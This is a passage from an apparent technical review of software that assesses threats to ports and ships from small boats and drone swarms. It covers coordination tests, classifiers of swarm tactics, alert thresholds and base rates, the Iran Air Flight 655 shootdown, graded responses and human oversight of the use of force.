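| Markov logic network | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Perimeter rule | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Hidden Markov model | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Conditional random field | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
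| Flag everything | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

(The paper labels the columns by training set. But the precision of flagging everything must equal the share of attacks in the test data, and the figures match the set named in each label, so the labels probably name the test sets.)

The network barely beat the perimeter rule on the first set, but beat it by a wide margin on the second, which had more harmless traffic. By the published figures, each method flagged a little over 300 of the 2,310 records, but the network caught all 35 attack records while the perimeter rule caught only about 13. Eight out of nine of the network's flags were still false alarms.

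The evidence is limited. The two sets of ten-second records contain about 13 minutes of attack in total, from a handful of runs. The researchers also labelled the records by hand according to how the boats seemed to be moving, which favours any method that uses movement.

The result is only weak evidence about joint assessment, even though the network can represent relations. All four inputs described one vessel: what it had just been doing, how far it was from the protected ship, whether it was heading toward the ship, and whether it was getting closer. No rule linked one attacker with another, and Auslander and colleagues left coordinated attacks to future work.

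Such a rule would be easy to write, for example "if one boat is attacking and another travels with it, the other is attacking too". It would also spread suspicion to every bystander near an attacker, so its weight would matter a lot. Computation could be a larger obstacle. The recordings held up to 24 tracks at once, which form 276 pairs and 2,024 groups of three. When the researchers added rules about how distances changed over time, training time rose from 82 seconds to 5 hours, testing time rose from 47 seconds to 3.5 minutes, and performance got worse.

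### Testing whether craft are coordinated

A defender can also test for coordination before considering what the group wants. *Multi-Agent Inverse RL for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination* (Snow and Krishnamurthy, 2025) presents a statistical test of whether drones tracked by a radar are coordinated. It defines a group as coordinated if it is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no member could do better without another doing worse.

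In their model the members share a limited budget, such as how visible the group as a whole may be to the radar. The radar's settings at time t, written αₜ, determine how much of the budget each kind of movement uses up. The group chooses its movements β to get the most from the budget:

maximise the weighted sum of the members' objectives, subject to αₜ · (sum of all β) ≤ 1

The analyst sees the settings and the movements but not the objectives, and tests whether any fixed objectives could explain the choices. Suppose a drone picks movement A when B would have used less of the budget, and later picks B when A would have used less. No fixed preference for the most useful affordable movement explains both choices. In general, the data are consistent if there are positive numbers u and λ such that, for every drone i and every pair of times s and t,

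uᵢₛ − uᵢₜ ≤ λᵢₜ × αₜ · (βᵢₛ − βᵢₜ)

A standard optimisation program can check this quickly and with little data. Measurements contain noise, so the inequalities will rarely hold exactly. The program therefore finds the smallest allowance that makes them hold, and rejects the hypothesis that the group is coordinating only if noise alone would be unlikely to produce an allowance that large.

Snow and Krishnamurthy assume that the group is coordinated, and their test limits the chance of wrongly rejecting that assumption. They call this error a false alarm, but for a port it means missing a coordinated group. The test does not limit how often unconnected craft pass as coordinated, and a single observation always passes.

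The published inequalities also contain no term that links one drone with another. The program calculates the allowance for each drone separately and takes the largest. Unconnected drones would therefore pass the test if each responded consistently to the radar, so a pass is better evidence of consistent behaviour than of teamwork. A defender would need further evidence before treating the drones as a group.

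If the defender does have that evidence, the method may help identify members' roles. It can estimate the members' objectives and weights, and the weights indicate whose objectives the group puts first. Snow and Krishnamurthy suggest this could reveal leaders.

A tester who worries more about false groups can start from the opposite assumption, that two boats are unconnected. The tester counts how often the boats turn at nearly the same time, then shifts one track forwards or backwards in time by a random interval and counts again, repeating the shift and recount a thousand times. If fewer than 50 of the shifted versions have at least as many shared turns as the real tracks, chance would produce a match this close less than 5% of the time.

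This test can wrongly link unconnected boats. A bend in the channel makes them turn together, so the comparison must allow for the route. Among 24 unconnected boats, a 5% error rate would link about 14 of the 276 pairs, so the tester needs a stricter standard when there are many tracks.

### Recognising a swarm's tactics

Other researchers assume the group has already been identified and classify how it attacks. In *Swarm Characteristics Classification Using Neural Networks*, Peltier, Kaminer and colleagues (2024) simulated 4,800 engagements between ten attackers and ten unarmed defenders. The attackers either divided the targets among themselves or each went for a nearby one, and they steered either towards the target's present position or towards the point where they expected to intercept it. These choices give four tactics, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

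The networks received only the attackers' positions and velocities. Their accuracy reached 97%, compared with 84% for a random forest, and most of them did nearly as well with the first 15% of an average engagement as with the first 40%. With heavy noise, the networks' accuracy fell to about 80%, mainly because they could no longer identify how the attackers were steering. They could still recognise more easily whether the attackers divided the targets, which is more useful to a defender deciding how many ships are in danger. The researchers describe this as detecting communication, but attackers that agreed on the targets beforehand could look the same.

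In each simulation, all the attackers used the same tactic and never changed it. The software also had complete tracks and never confused one attacker with another. A team with an attacker and a decoy breaks the first assumption because its members deliberately behave differently, yet the network would have to give the whole team one label. Peltier and colleagues say that real attackers are likely to mix and switch tactics, and leave both to future work.

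In a follow-up, *Swarm Characteristic Classification using Robust Neural Networks with Optimized Controllable Inputs*, Peltier, Kaminer and colleagues (2025) kept those assumptions but varied the number of defenders, their movements and the noise. A network trained on one pattern of defender movement did poorly when the defenders moved very differently. One trained on all five patterns stayed above 90% on every pattern except the one in which the defenders flew straight at the attackers, a pattern that gave the attackers little reason to manoeuvre.

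The researchers then let a program choose the defenders' movements so that the attackers' reactions would reveal their tactic. In one simulated engagement, the network gave the correct tactic an average probability of about 99.75% across the four tactics. A port could use the same idea by moving a patrol boat and watching which craft respond. The simulated attackers never ignored the defenders' movements or faked a response, but a team that expected the test could do either. Harmless boats also react to a patrol boat, usually by getting out of its way. Neither study included harmless craft, so these networks cannot tell an attack from harmless traffic.

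Software can handle a change of target more easily if it allows for one from the start. *Online Attack Intent Recognition for Aerial Vehicles Based on Interacting Multiple Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each possible target its own model of how an aircraft would move to intercept it. The method runs all the models at once and shifts probability between them as new measurements arrive. In simulation, it followed aircraft that changed targets during the approach and recognised intentions over 40% faster than general models of motion did.

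An invented example shows why this matters for feints. Suppose an aircraft has flown towards ship A for so long that the odds that its target is ship B are 1 in 10,000. It then turns, and each new measurement is three times as probable if B is the target. Software that assumes a fixed target needs nine measurements before it rates B as the more likely target. If the software allows a 2% chance of a switch at every step, it needs only four. The drawback is that it can never be quite certain about an aircraft that isn't going to switch.

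### Separate pairs or whole formations

An air defence can assess many attackers without using group hypotheses. *Attack Intent Recognition for Incoming Vehicles Based on Deep Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) splits an engagement between swarms into one-on-one pairs and treats each pair as independent. A neural network estimates the probability of attack in each pair, and the method combines the estimates by assuming that the possible attacks are mutually exclusive.

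Suppose the network gives one vehicle a probability of 0.8 of attacking ship A and 0.3 of attacking ship B. The product for "A and not B" is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, for "B and not A" 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and for "neither" 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. Attacking both is impossible, so each product is divided by their total, 0.76, which gives 74% for A, 8% for B and 18% for neither. This example is illustrative and does not come from the paper.

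Splitting the assessment into vehicle-ship pairs saves a great deal of computation. Ten vehicles and four ships make 40 pairs, but nearly 10 million combinations of targets if each vehicle can attack one ship or none. In simulation, the method averaged 96.16% accuracy after 1.5 seconds, while the best of three alternatives reached 93.11% after 3 seconds.

Treating each pair of vehicle and target as independent ignores useful information when attackers work together. If three vehicles are already heading for ship A and the swarm divides its targets, a fourth is more likely to be going for ship B, but a method that assumes independence can't use that information. It also can't account for how one vehicle's feint makes another's quiet approach more suspicious. The high accuracy in the simulation measures how well the method identifies each vehicle's target, not the team's plan.

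*A Rule-Based Agent for Unmanned Systems with TDGG and VGD* (2024) describes software that identifies formations first and then judges each formation's intention. The software divides the airspace into a grid, and each aircraft adds one to the count in the cells around it. The aircraft near the cell with the highest count become a candidate formation. The software removes them from the grid and repeats the process until no dense area is left. It then checks earlier positions and keeps a candidate only if its members have stayed together and the area they occupy has not drifted too far.

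In a worked case with 19 aircraft, the software found four candidates and dropped one because its area had moved. A standard clustering method, k-means, produced the correct grouping in 2% of 60 runs and the same wrong grouping in 95%. The test covers one scene, and the paper appears to have no independent source for the correct answer, so the result doesn't establish how often k-means fails in general. It does show that two reasonable methods can group the same aircraft differently, and that a method can repeat the same mistake consistently. In a simulated battle, the software recognised six fighters assembling but reported no intention for at least four others that were also assembling.

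The software infers a formation's intention from its main type of aircraft and the assets in its area, so a few aircraft with a different purpose get the majority's label. A joint assessment with roles needs information about how the members differ, which a single label for the formation leaves out, and about what they do for each other, which is lost when pairs are treated separately.

Graph neural networks are one way to keep both, because they represent each craft as a point and pass information along links between nearby craft. The evidence for them is weak so far. *DroneShield-AI* (Bayizere, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports that such a network recognised simulated group behaviours with 98.5% accuracy, while a simple model using 11 summary features reached 99.5%. The network handled added noise better than the simple model, but its accuracy was only a little over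 60% when several conditions changed at once, compared with 25% for guessing.

The simple model's near-perfect score suggests that the simulated behaviours were too easy to tell apart. Bayizere wrote the behaviours himself because, he says, there are no public data on real hostile swarms that coordinate. Peltier and colleagues also searched for real swarm data, but found only about ten engagements from a student competition, which were of little use for training.

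### Fishing fleets and regattas

A good test for coordination should also detect fishing fleets and regattas, because both are coordinated. A system that treats coordination as evidence of hostility would therefore routinely flag fishing fleets as possible threats.

The clearest example of that risk is how one of the few real datasets was made. In 2023 the British defence laboratory Dstl and the Royal Navy ran a five-day trial in the Solent, the strait between the Isle of Wight and the English mainland. According to the Royal Navy (2023), 13 vessels performed close formations, convoys, attack profiles and beach landings in front of more than 50 cameras and other sensors. Some participants landed like a trained team, and others left their boats in deliberate disorder.

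The trial was meant to help train software to distinguish people acting in a coordinated way, such as military personnel, from people acting haphazardly, such as civilians. That distinction may work on a beach, but it would class a regatta as military and a disorderly group of attackers as civilian. The Royal Navy reported what the trial collected but gave no detection results. A larger trial at Portland Harbour, described in the UK government's *Largest ever UK defence AI trial conducted across land, sea and air* (2025), also gathered data, but for detecting and recognising targets rather than judging groups.

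The software would do better to assess what the group is coordinating around. Racing yachts turn at their marks wherever the warship is anchored, but attackers have to position themselves around the ship. A port can load race courses and fishing seasons into the system to account for expected harmless groups, and learn from its own records how such groups usually move.

An attacker can also read the race notice. If the software recognises a regatta of 40 yachts and lowers every yacht's score, a hostile boat among them has its score lowered too. Identifying what a group is doing must not clear every boat in it. The system should still consider that one may be an attacker among bystanders, and check whether each boat fits the explanation, for example whether it rounds the marks and responds to the others as a competitor would. Equally, one hostile boat in a fishing fleet is no reason to treat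 its neighbours as accomplices.

### When the group is wrong or hard to see

A grouping mistake can undo the benefit of joint assessment. Suppose two attackers have a ratio of 10 each, which makes 100 together. If the software splits them up, it scores each boat at only 10. If it adds three bystanders with ratios of 0.5 and treats all five as hostile, the joint ratio is 100 × 0.5³ = 12.5. Either mistake cuts the ratio by about nine-tenths.

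Considering several possible groupings reduces this loss, but there are too many to try them all. A designer can limit the search to groups whose members could threaten the same asset within the same period, instead of groups that look like a formation. This rule still finds accomplices who stay apart, but it also includes many unrelated boats.

Some adversaries will avoid visible coordination altogether, like the drones in the study by Probine and colleagues, which never reacted to each other. The result such a team needs is harder to hide. For example, its members may have to arrive at the same time to overwhelm the guards.

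Arriving together can be strong evidence of coordination. Suppose five unconnected boats will each reach the berth at some random moment in the next hour. The chance that all five arrive within the same five minutes is about 1 in 4,400. Ferry timetables and tides make real arrivals much less random, and the software can only estimate arrival times while boats can still change speed. An adversary can also hide the coordination by spreading the arrivals out, but the guards can then deal with the boats one after another, so the team loses part of the advantage of having several boats.

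Nobody has yet measured how large that effect is for a realistic defence. As far as their published descriptions show, none of the studies in this section tested its method on a group that was trying to be mistaken for something else. In Snow and Krishnamurthy's model, the drones limit how precisely radar can measure them, which hides their movements but doesn't suggest a false purpose. In the 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, aircraft switch targets, which is closer to a feint, though a change of target is not necessarily meant to mislead. Bayizere names imitation of civilian flights as a likely form of evasion but doesn't test it.

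The closest evidence comes from the feints in DARPA's wargames and the online experiment on how a team will divide, but neither tested the assessment software used by ports or ships.

To check whether a joint score uses the relations between boats, a tester can first take a simulated group attack and replace the attacker's companions with unrelated boats that have the same individual scores. If the joint score stays the same, the software is only adding up individual scores. The next test uses a team whose planner can see the defender's reactions and change every member's role between attempts, alongside real fleets and races from the port's records. The joint method is worth the extra computation only if it detects more of those attacks than individual scoring does at the same false-alarm rate.

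## Setting alert thresholds and deciding what to do

An evaluator can find out which of two methods is better by comparing them at equal false-alarm rates, but a port also needs to know whether either is good enough to use. That depends on how many alerts the guards receive, how often the alerts are right, and what the guards can do about them in time.

### From score to alert

Software turns a score into an alert by comparing it with a threshold. Because recorded attacks are scarce, designers usually set the threshold to flag an acceptable share of harmless traffic. That share can refer to single checks or to whole encounters. The software in *When appearance and motion disagree* checked each track once a minute and raised an alarm if any score exceeded the threshold. If each check has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm and an encounter includes 20 independent checks, the chance of at least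 one false alarm during the encounter is 1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

That study's combined check on speed and closing rate flagged 12.3% of harmless encounters with recreational craft. A port with 200 such encounters a day would receive about 25 alerts. Suppose that one encounter in 100,000 is an attack (a figure assumed for illustration) and that the software flags 94% of attacks. Then

probability that an alert is real = (0.00001 × 0.94) / (0.00001 × 0.94 + 0.99999 × 0.123) ≈ 1 in 13,000

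At that rate the port would face one attack in about 500 days, and about 12,300 false alarms over the same period. The 12.3% false alarm rate comes from 31 false alarms in 253 encounters, so the true rate is plausibly between 9% and 17%, or 18 to 34 false alarms a day. The next table varies the assumptions but keeps detection at 94%, which is generous because reducing false alarms usually means missing more attacks.

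| Share of encounters that are attacks | Alert is real, at 12.3% false alarms | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 110 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 130 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 2 |

The alerts still carry information. Each one raises the odds of an attack almost eightfold, but from a very low starting point.

### A separate threshold for each response

Let C be the cost of a response if the boat turns out to be harmless, and B the harm that the response prevents if the boat is hostile. The response is worth making when

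odds that the boat is hostile > C / B

If the odds that a boat is an attacker are 1 in 13,000, turning a camera towards it is easy to justify, because this takes a few seconds and might help to save a ship. But a port that fired at every such alert would hit about 13,000 harmless boats for each attacker, so each more forceful response needs much stronger evidence.

A designer who suspects deception may want to lower the alert threshold. In an invented example, half the attackers head straight in and the other half imitate harmless boats perfectly, so the software flags the imitators as often as it flags harmless boats.

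| | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless encounters flagged | 12.3% | 30% |
| Direct attacks flagged | 94% | 98% |
| Imitators flagged | 12.3% | 30% |
| All attacks flagged | 53% | 64% |
| Alerts a day | 25 | 60 |
| Likelihood ratio of an alert | 4.3 | 2.1 |

The more sensitive alarm raises detection by 11 percentage points, but it also gives the port 35 more alerts a day, and each alert is half as strong as evidence of a threat. Most of the extra detection comes from flagging boats almost at random. An adversary could also send harmless boats to set off the alarm and tire the guards.

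Reifschneider recommends setting the limits from harmless local traffic and keeping them fixed during operation. Changing them on a hunch invalidates the measured false-alarm rate. A specific warning, such as intelligence that an attack on this berth is likely tonight, is different because it raises the prior odds that any given boat is hostile. It can justify low-effort checks on boats with lower scores, or putting a patrol boat on the water in advance. General knowledge that attackers use disguises makes reassuring evidence weaker but doesn't raise those odds.

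### Iran Air Flight 655

After Iraqi missiles hit USS Stark in 1987, the US Navy revised its rules for the Persian Gulf and stressed that captains didn't have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield with both civil and military traffic. Seven minutes later, the cruiser shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

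The ship had recorded its sensor data, so the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) could compare the measurements with what the crew reported.

| | Recorded data | What crew members reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | climbing throughout, 13,500 feet when hit | descending, about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | about 380 knots | about 445 knots |
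| IFF reply | one code, of the kind civil aircraft use | also a military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Route | inside a 20-mile-wide airway, 3.4 miles from its centre | away from the line that airliners kept to, and turning towards a US ship |

The military code probably came from another aircraft. An operator had selected the airliner on his display, but for almost 90 seconds his IFF equipment kept interrogating the area around Bandar Abbas instead of following the airliner. A military aircraft on the ground there could have replied. The operator announced a possible F-14, and a colleague put that label on the large screen in front of the captain.

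A petty officer then reported that the aircraft was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. Navy medical staff suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress unconsciously fits new data to the situation he expects. Another possibility, according to the investigation, is that he simply read out ranges that others took for altitudes, or mixed up the two numbers. The captain's main adviser on air defence passed the reports on without checking the altitude on his own console.

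General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been decisive, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought this unlikely. The investigation concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on his ship's data system, but it found no negligence and recommended no discipline. The US military was judging its own personnel and had no access to the wreckage or the flight recorder. Its account of the aircraft's path is better supported than its verdict on blame, because a second US ship, USS Sides, independently observed the climb and the civilian transponder code.

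Suspicion of deception also shaped the assessment. Crowe wrote that an attacker could send a civil code, and would probably prefer to fly in an air corridor if that confused the target. He was right on both points, but a ship that gives no weight to any sign an attacker could fake leaves an airliner with almost no way to show that it is harmless. Crowe told reporters that the captain "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" that the aircraft had not come to join the fight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. A crew member had labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" as it flew out over the water, and Crowe thought the crew would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 report.

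Airlines had scheduled ten civil flights from Bandar Abbas that day, which suggested that the aircraft could be an airliner. The operator who later announced the possible F-14 checked the timetable when the aircraft appeared, but Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late. The captain of Sides, who had different duties and was not fighting the gunboats, judged that the aircraft was not a threat. He considered its path relative to his ship, the absence of fighter radar signals and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships.

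### Responses that gain information

A graded response starts with steps that barely inconvenience a harmless crew and give the defender information before anyone considers force. A port might point a camera at a boat, call it by radio, signal with lights or a loudhailer, send a patrol boat to inspect it, and order it to stop or turn away.

Watching a good imitator for longer reveals little more. An order forces it to obey or refuse before its final approach, and obeying hinders an attacker far more than a fishing crew.

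Suppose 2% of harmless boats keep coming after a patrol boat orders them to stop, while 90% of attackers do. Ignoring the order then has a likelihood ratio of 45 and raises the odds that a boat is attacking from 1 in 13,000 to about 1 in 290. Suppose the patrol boat then blocks the way, and 5% of the remaining harmless boats try to get past it, compared with 90% of the remaining attackers. The odds rise to about 1 in 16. Even a boat that ignores the order and tries to get past the patrol boat is probably harmless in this example. An attacker who obeys the order may look harmless but has stopped approaching, so the order still protects the asset.

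Silence is much weaker evidence of hostile intent than disobeying an order the crew has plainly received. The airliner's pilot never answered the American calls. Investigators judged that he was busy with the climb and air traffic control, and was probably not listening to the distress frequency. Some calls were addressed to an "Iranian F-14", so an airline pilot would have had little reason to think they were meant for him. The investigators recommended that warnings state the aircraft's transponder code and its position relative to a landmark, so that the pilot can tell who is being called.

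Many small boats carry no radio. If 30% of harmless boats can't hear a call and attackers never answer, one unanswered call has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3. Four more unanswered calls on the same channel add nothing if the missing radio explains all five. Software that treated the five calls as independent evidence would multiply their ratios and get about 411. A defender learns more by switching to a loudhailer, a light or a patrol boat.

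Replies to radio challenges can mislead too. On the same day, Vincennes challenged an Iranian patrol aircraft, which replied that it was on a search mission and would stay clear. It later turned towards the ship, which made the crew more suspicious. A craft can easily lie about its intentions, so what it does after replying matters more than what it said.

Challenges can also put people in danger. In June 1988 a British Airways flight obeyed a course instruction from USS Halyburton and immediately had a near miss with another civil aircraft. A port that orders boats to turn should make sure they have safe water to turn into.

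Warning shots belong near the end of the sequence. The evening before the airliner was hit, the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery fired one at Iranian boats that had been firing rockets at a Danish ship, and the boats withdrew. Those boats were already clearly hostile, but a shot at an unidentified boat may frighten a harmless crew into manoeuvring unpredictably.

The steps also have to fit within the warning time. In Reifschneider's simulations, the median warning was about six minutes for boats that ran in from 6 nautical miles at the speed of real attack craft. If checking the camera takes one minute, a radio challenge takes another, and the patrol boat needs three to arrive, one minute remains. A port can save time by sending the patrol boat during the radio challenge.

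If 25 alerts arrive at random over eight hours and each inspection takes 15 minutes, a single patrol boat will be busy with an earlier inspection when about 44% of the alerts arrive. A port should therefore use cameras and radio to settle most alerts and send the patrol boat only to those that remain unexplained.

### Operators who receive the alerts

People can miss obvious events on a screen. Reifschneider cites a simulated closed-circuit television watch in which two-thirds of the operators missed a conspicuous event within their field of attention, and experienced staff did no better than novices. This result supports using automated alerts but doesn't show that they solve the problem.

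With the base rate in the example, an operator who dismissed every alert would be right 12,999 times out of 13,000. Ignoring the software would therefore look like good judgement until an attack happened. False alarms can in this way lead to alert fatigue, in which operators stop giving alerts proper attention. A supervisor can't detect the problem from the operator's accuracy on real traffic. Simulated attacks on the display give a better measure, provided that guards on the water know which contacts are simulated. With one simulated attack a week, roughly one alert in 170 would be worth finding, which also gives operators a reason to keep looking. Reifschneider proposes trials with operators to measure whether his alerts improve identification and intervention without causing alert fatigue.

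Operators can also trust the software too much. Suppose operators working alone judge 80% of cases correctly, both overall and in the cases the software gets wrong. If the software is right 90% of the time and they always follow it, their accuracy rises to 90% overall but falls from 80% to zero in the cases where the software is wrong. The higher average doesn't help against an adversary who can produce those cases on purpose. A trial should therefore report separately how often operators follow wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice.

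On Vincennes, people gave the wrong advice even though the machine's data were right. The air-defence adviser had the conflicting altitude in front of him, but said he had no reason to doubt colleagues he knew to be reliable, so making the evidence available was not enough. The captain's large screen could not display altitude in real time, and he relied on spoken reports. Crowe recommended separating vital information from other data and considering a display showing whether an aircraft is climbing or descending.

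That recommendation is sensible, but the investigation didn't test it. A warning light for conflicting evidence may also not be enough, because the naval officers whom Liebhaber and Feher studied often explained away values that didn't fit their assessment. A display could instead show the contradiction next to the label, for example "reported descending, measured climbing", and require the operator to resolve it before passing the label on. A designer would need to test whether this corrects mistakes or only adds delay, using cases in which the software is wrong and cases in which the operator is wrong.

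How much to automate depends on the task. In *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, Johnson, Green and colleagues divide the process from first detection to assessing an attack's effect into 28 functions, and observe that functions with more decision risk often require human involvement. Their list includes updating a track, where a mistake is usually much easier to correct than one in checking the rules of engagement, which is also on the list. Software can reasonably rank contacts without approval for each one, while a person decides whether to use force.

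### Current rules on human judgement

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, with no single level that fits every case. A commentary in War on the Rocks points out that the directive bans no type of autonomous weapon. The directive also excludes systems that aren't weapon systems, so software that only advises a port's guards would seem to fall outside it, even if its advice leads them to fire.

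For weapons that it does cover, the policy requires rigorous verification and appropriate performance under realistic conditions, according to a U.S. Department of War release. An evaluator can reasonably argue that realistic conditions include an adversary who imitates civilians. An update to the directive is pending, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely confuse the directive's categories, such as semi-autonomous and operator-supervised systems. Allies also lack a single standard, and an article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, finds three policy formulations among Australia's coalition partners.

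International humanitarian law already applies to these weapons. As News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. A radio call or an inspection can be such a precaution when there is time.

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. In November 2026 a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave government experts two years to develop an instrument. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that the experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia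 and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. For now, a port or navy has to write its own rules for which responses its software may start and which need a person's approval.

### What an evaluation report should contain

An evaluator should ask for detection rates by type of attack and by the class of vessel the attacker imitates, with the number of independent cases behind each rate. Those rates should exclude alarms that began before the attack. Reifschneider's closing-rate check raised such alarms on 27% of the tracks in the main set of replays.

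False-alarm rates need the same breakdown by class. The overall rate was 4.9%, but the rate for recreational craft was 12.3%. The check flagged none of 43 fishing encounters and none of 52 sailing encounters, but samples this small establish little about those classes, since zero out of 43 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 7%. The report should convert each rate into alerts per day for the port's own traffic, because that number determines how many guards and boats the port needs.

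Evaluations should report warning time as a distribution, counting missed attacks as zero, alongside the time each response takes. A median warning of six minutes is too short for a port whose patrol boat needs eight to respond, and the median can be long enough even when many attacks give no warning.

Different kinds of failure should also be reported separately. Reifschneider argues that a single attack-success rate may not show whether another layer stops an attack that defeats the camera. The table includes his camera and motion failures and adds failures that occur later, when people have to respond.

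| Failure | What the report should count | What might still catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The camera misses the craft | radar tracks with no matching detection | the presence check |
| The camera gives a harmless label | hostile craft labelled as each harmless class | checks on speed and closing rate |
| The movement raises no alarm | attacks that pass every motion check | a challenge or patrol, if one takes place anyway |
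| The software can't assess the craft | contacts with no usable class or too short a track | an operator, if the display marks them as unchecked |
| The operator dismisses a correct alert | simulated attacks that operators reject | a second operator or a later alert |
| The response comes too late | correct alerts with less warning than the response needs | physical barriers around the asset |
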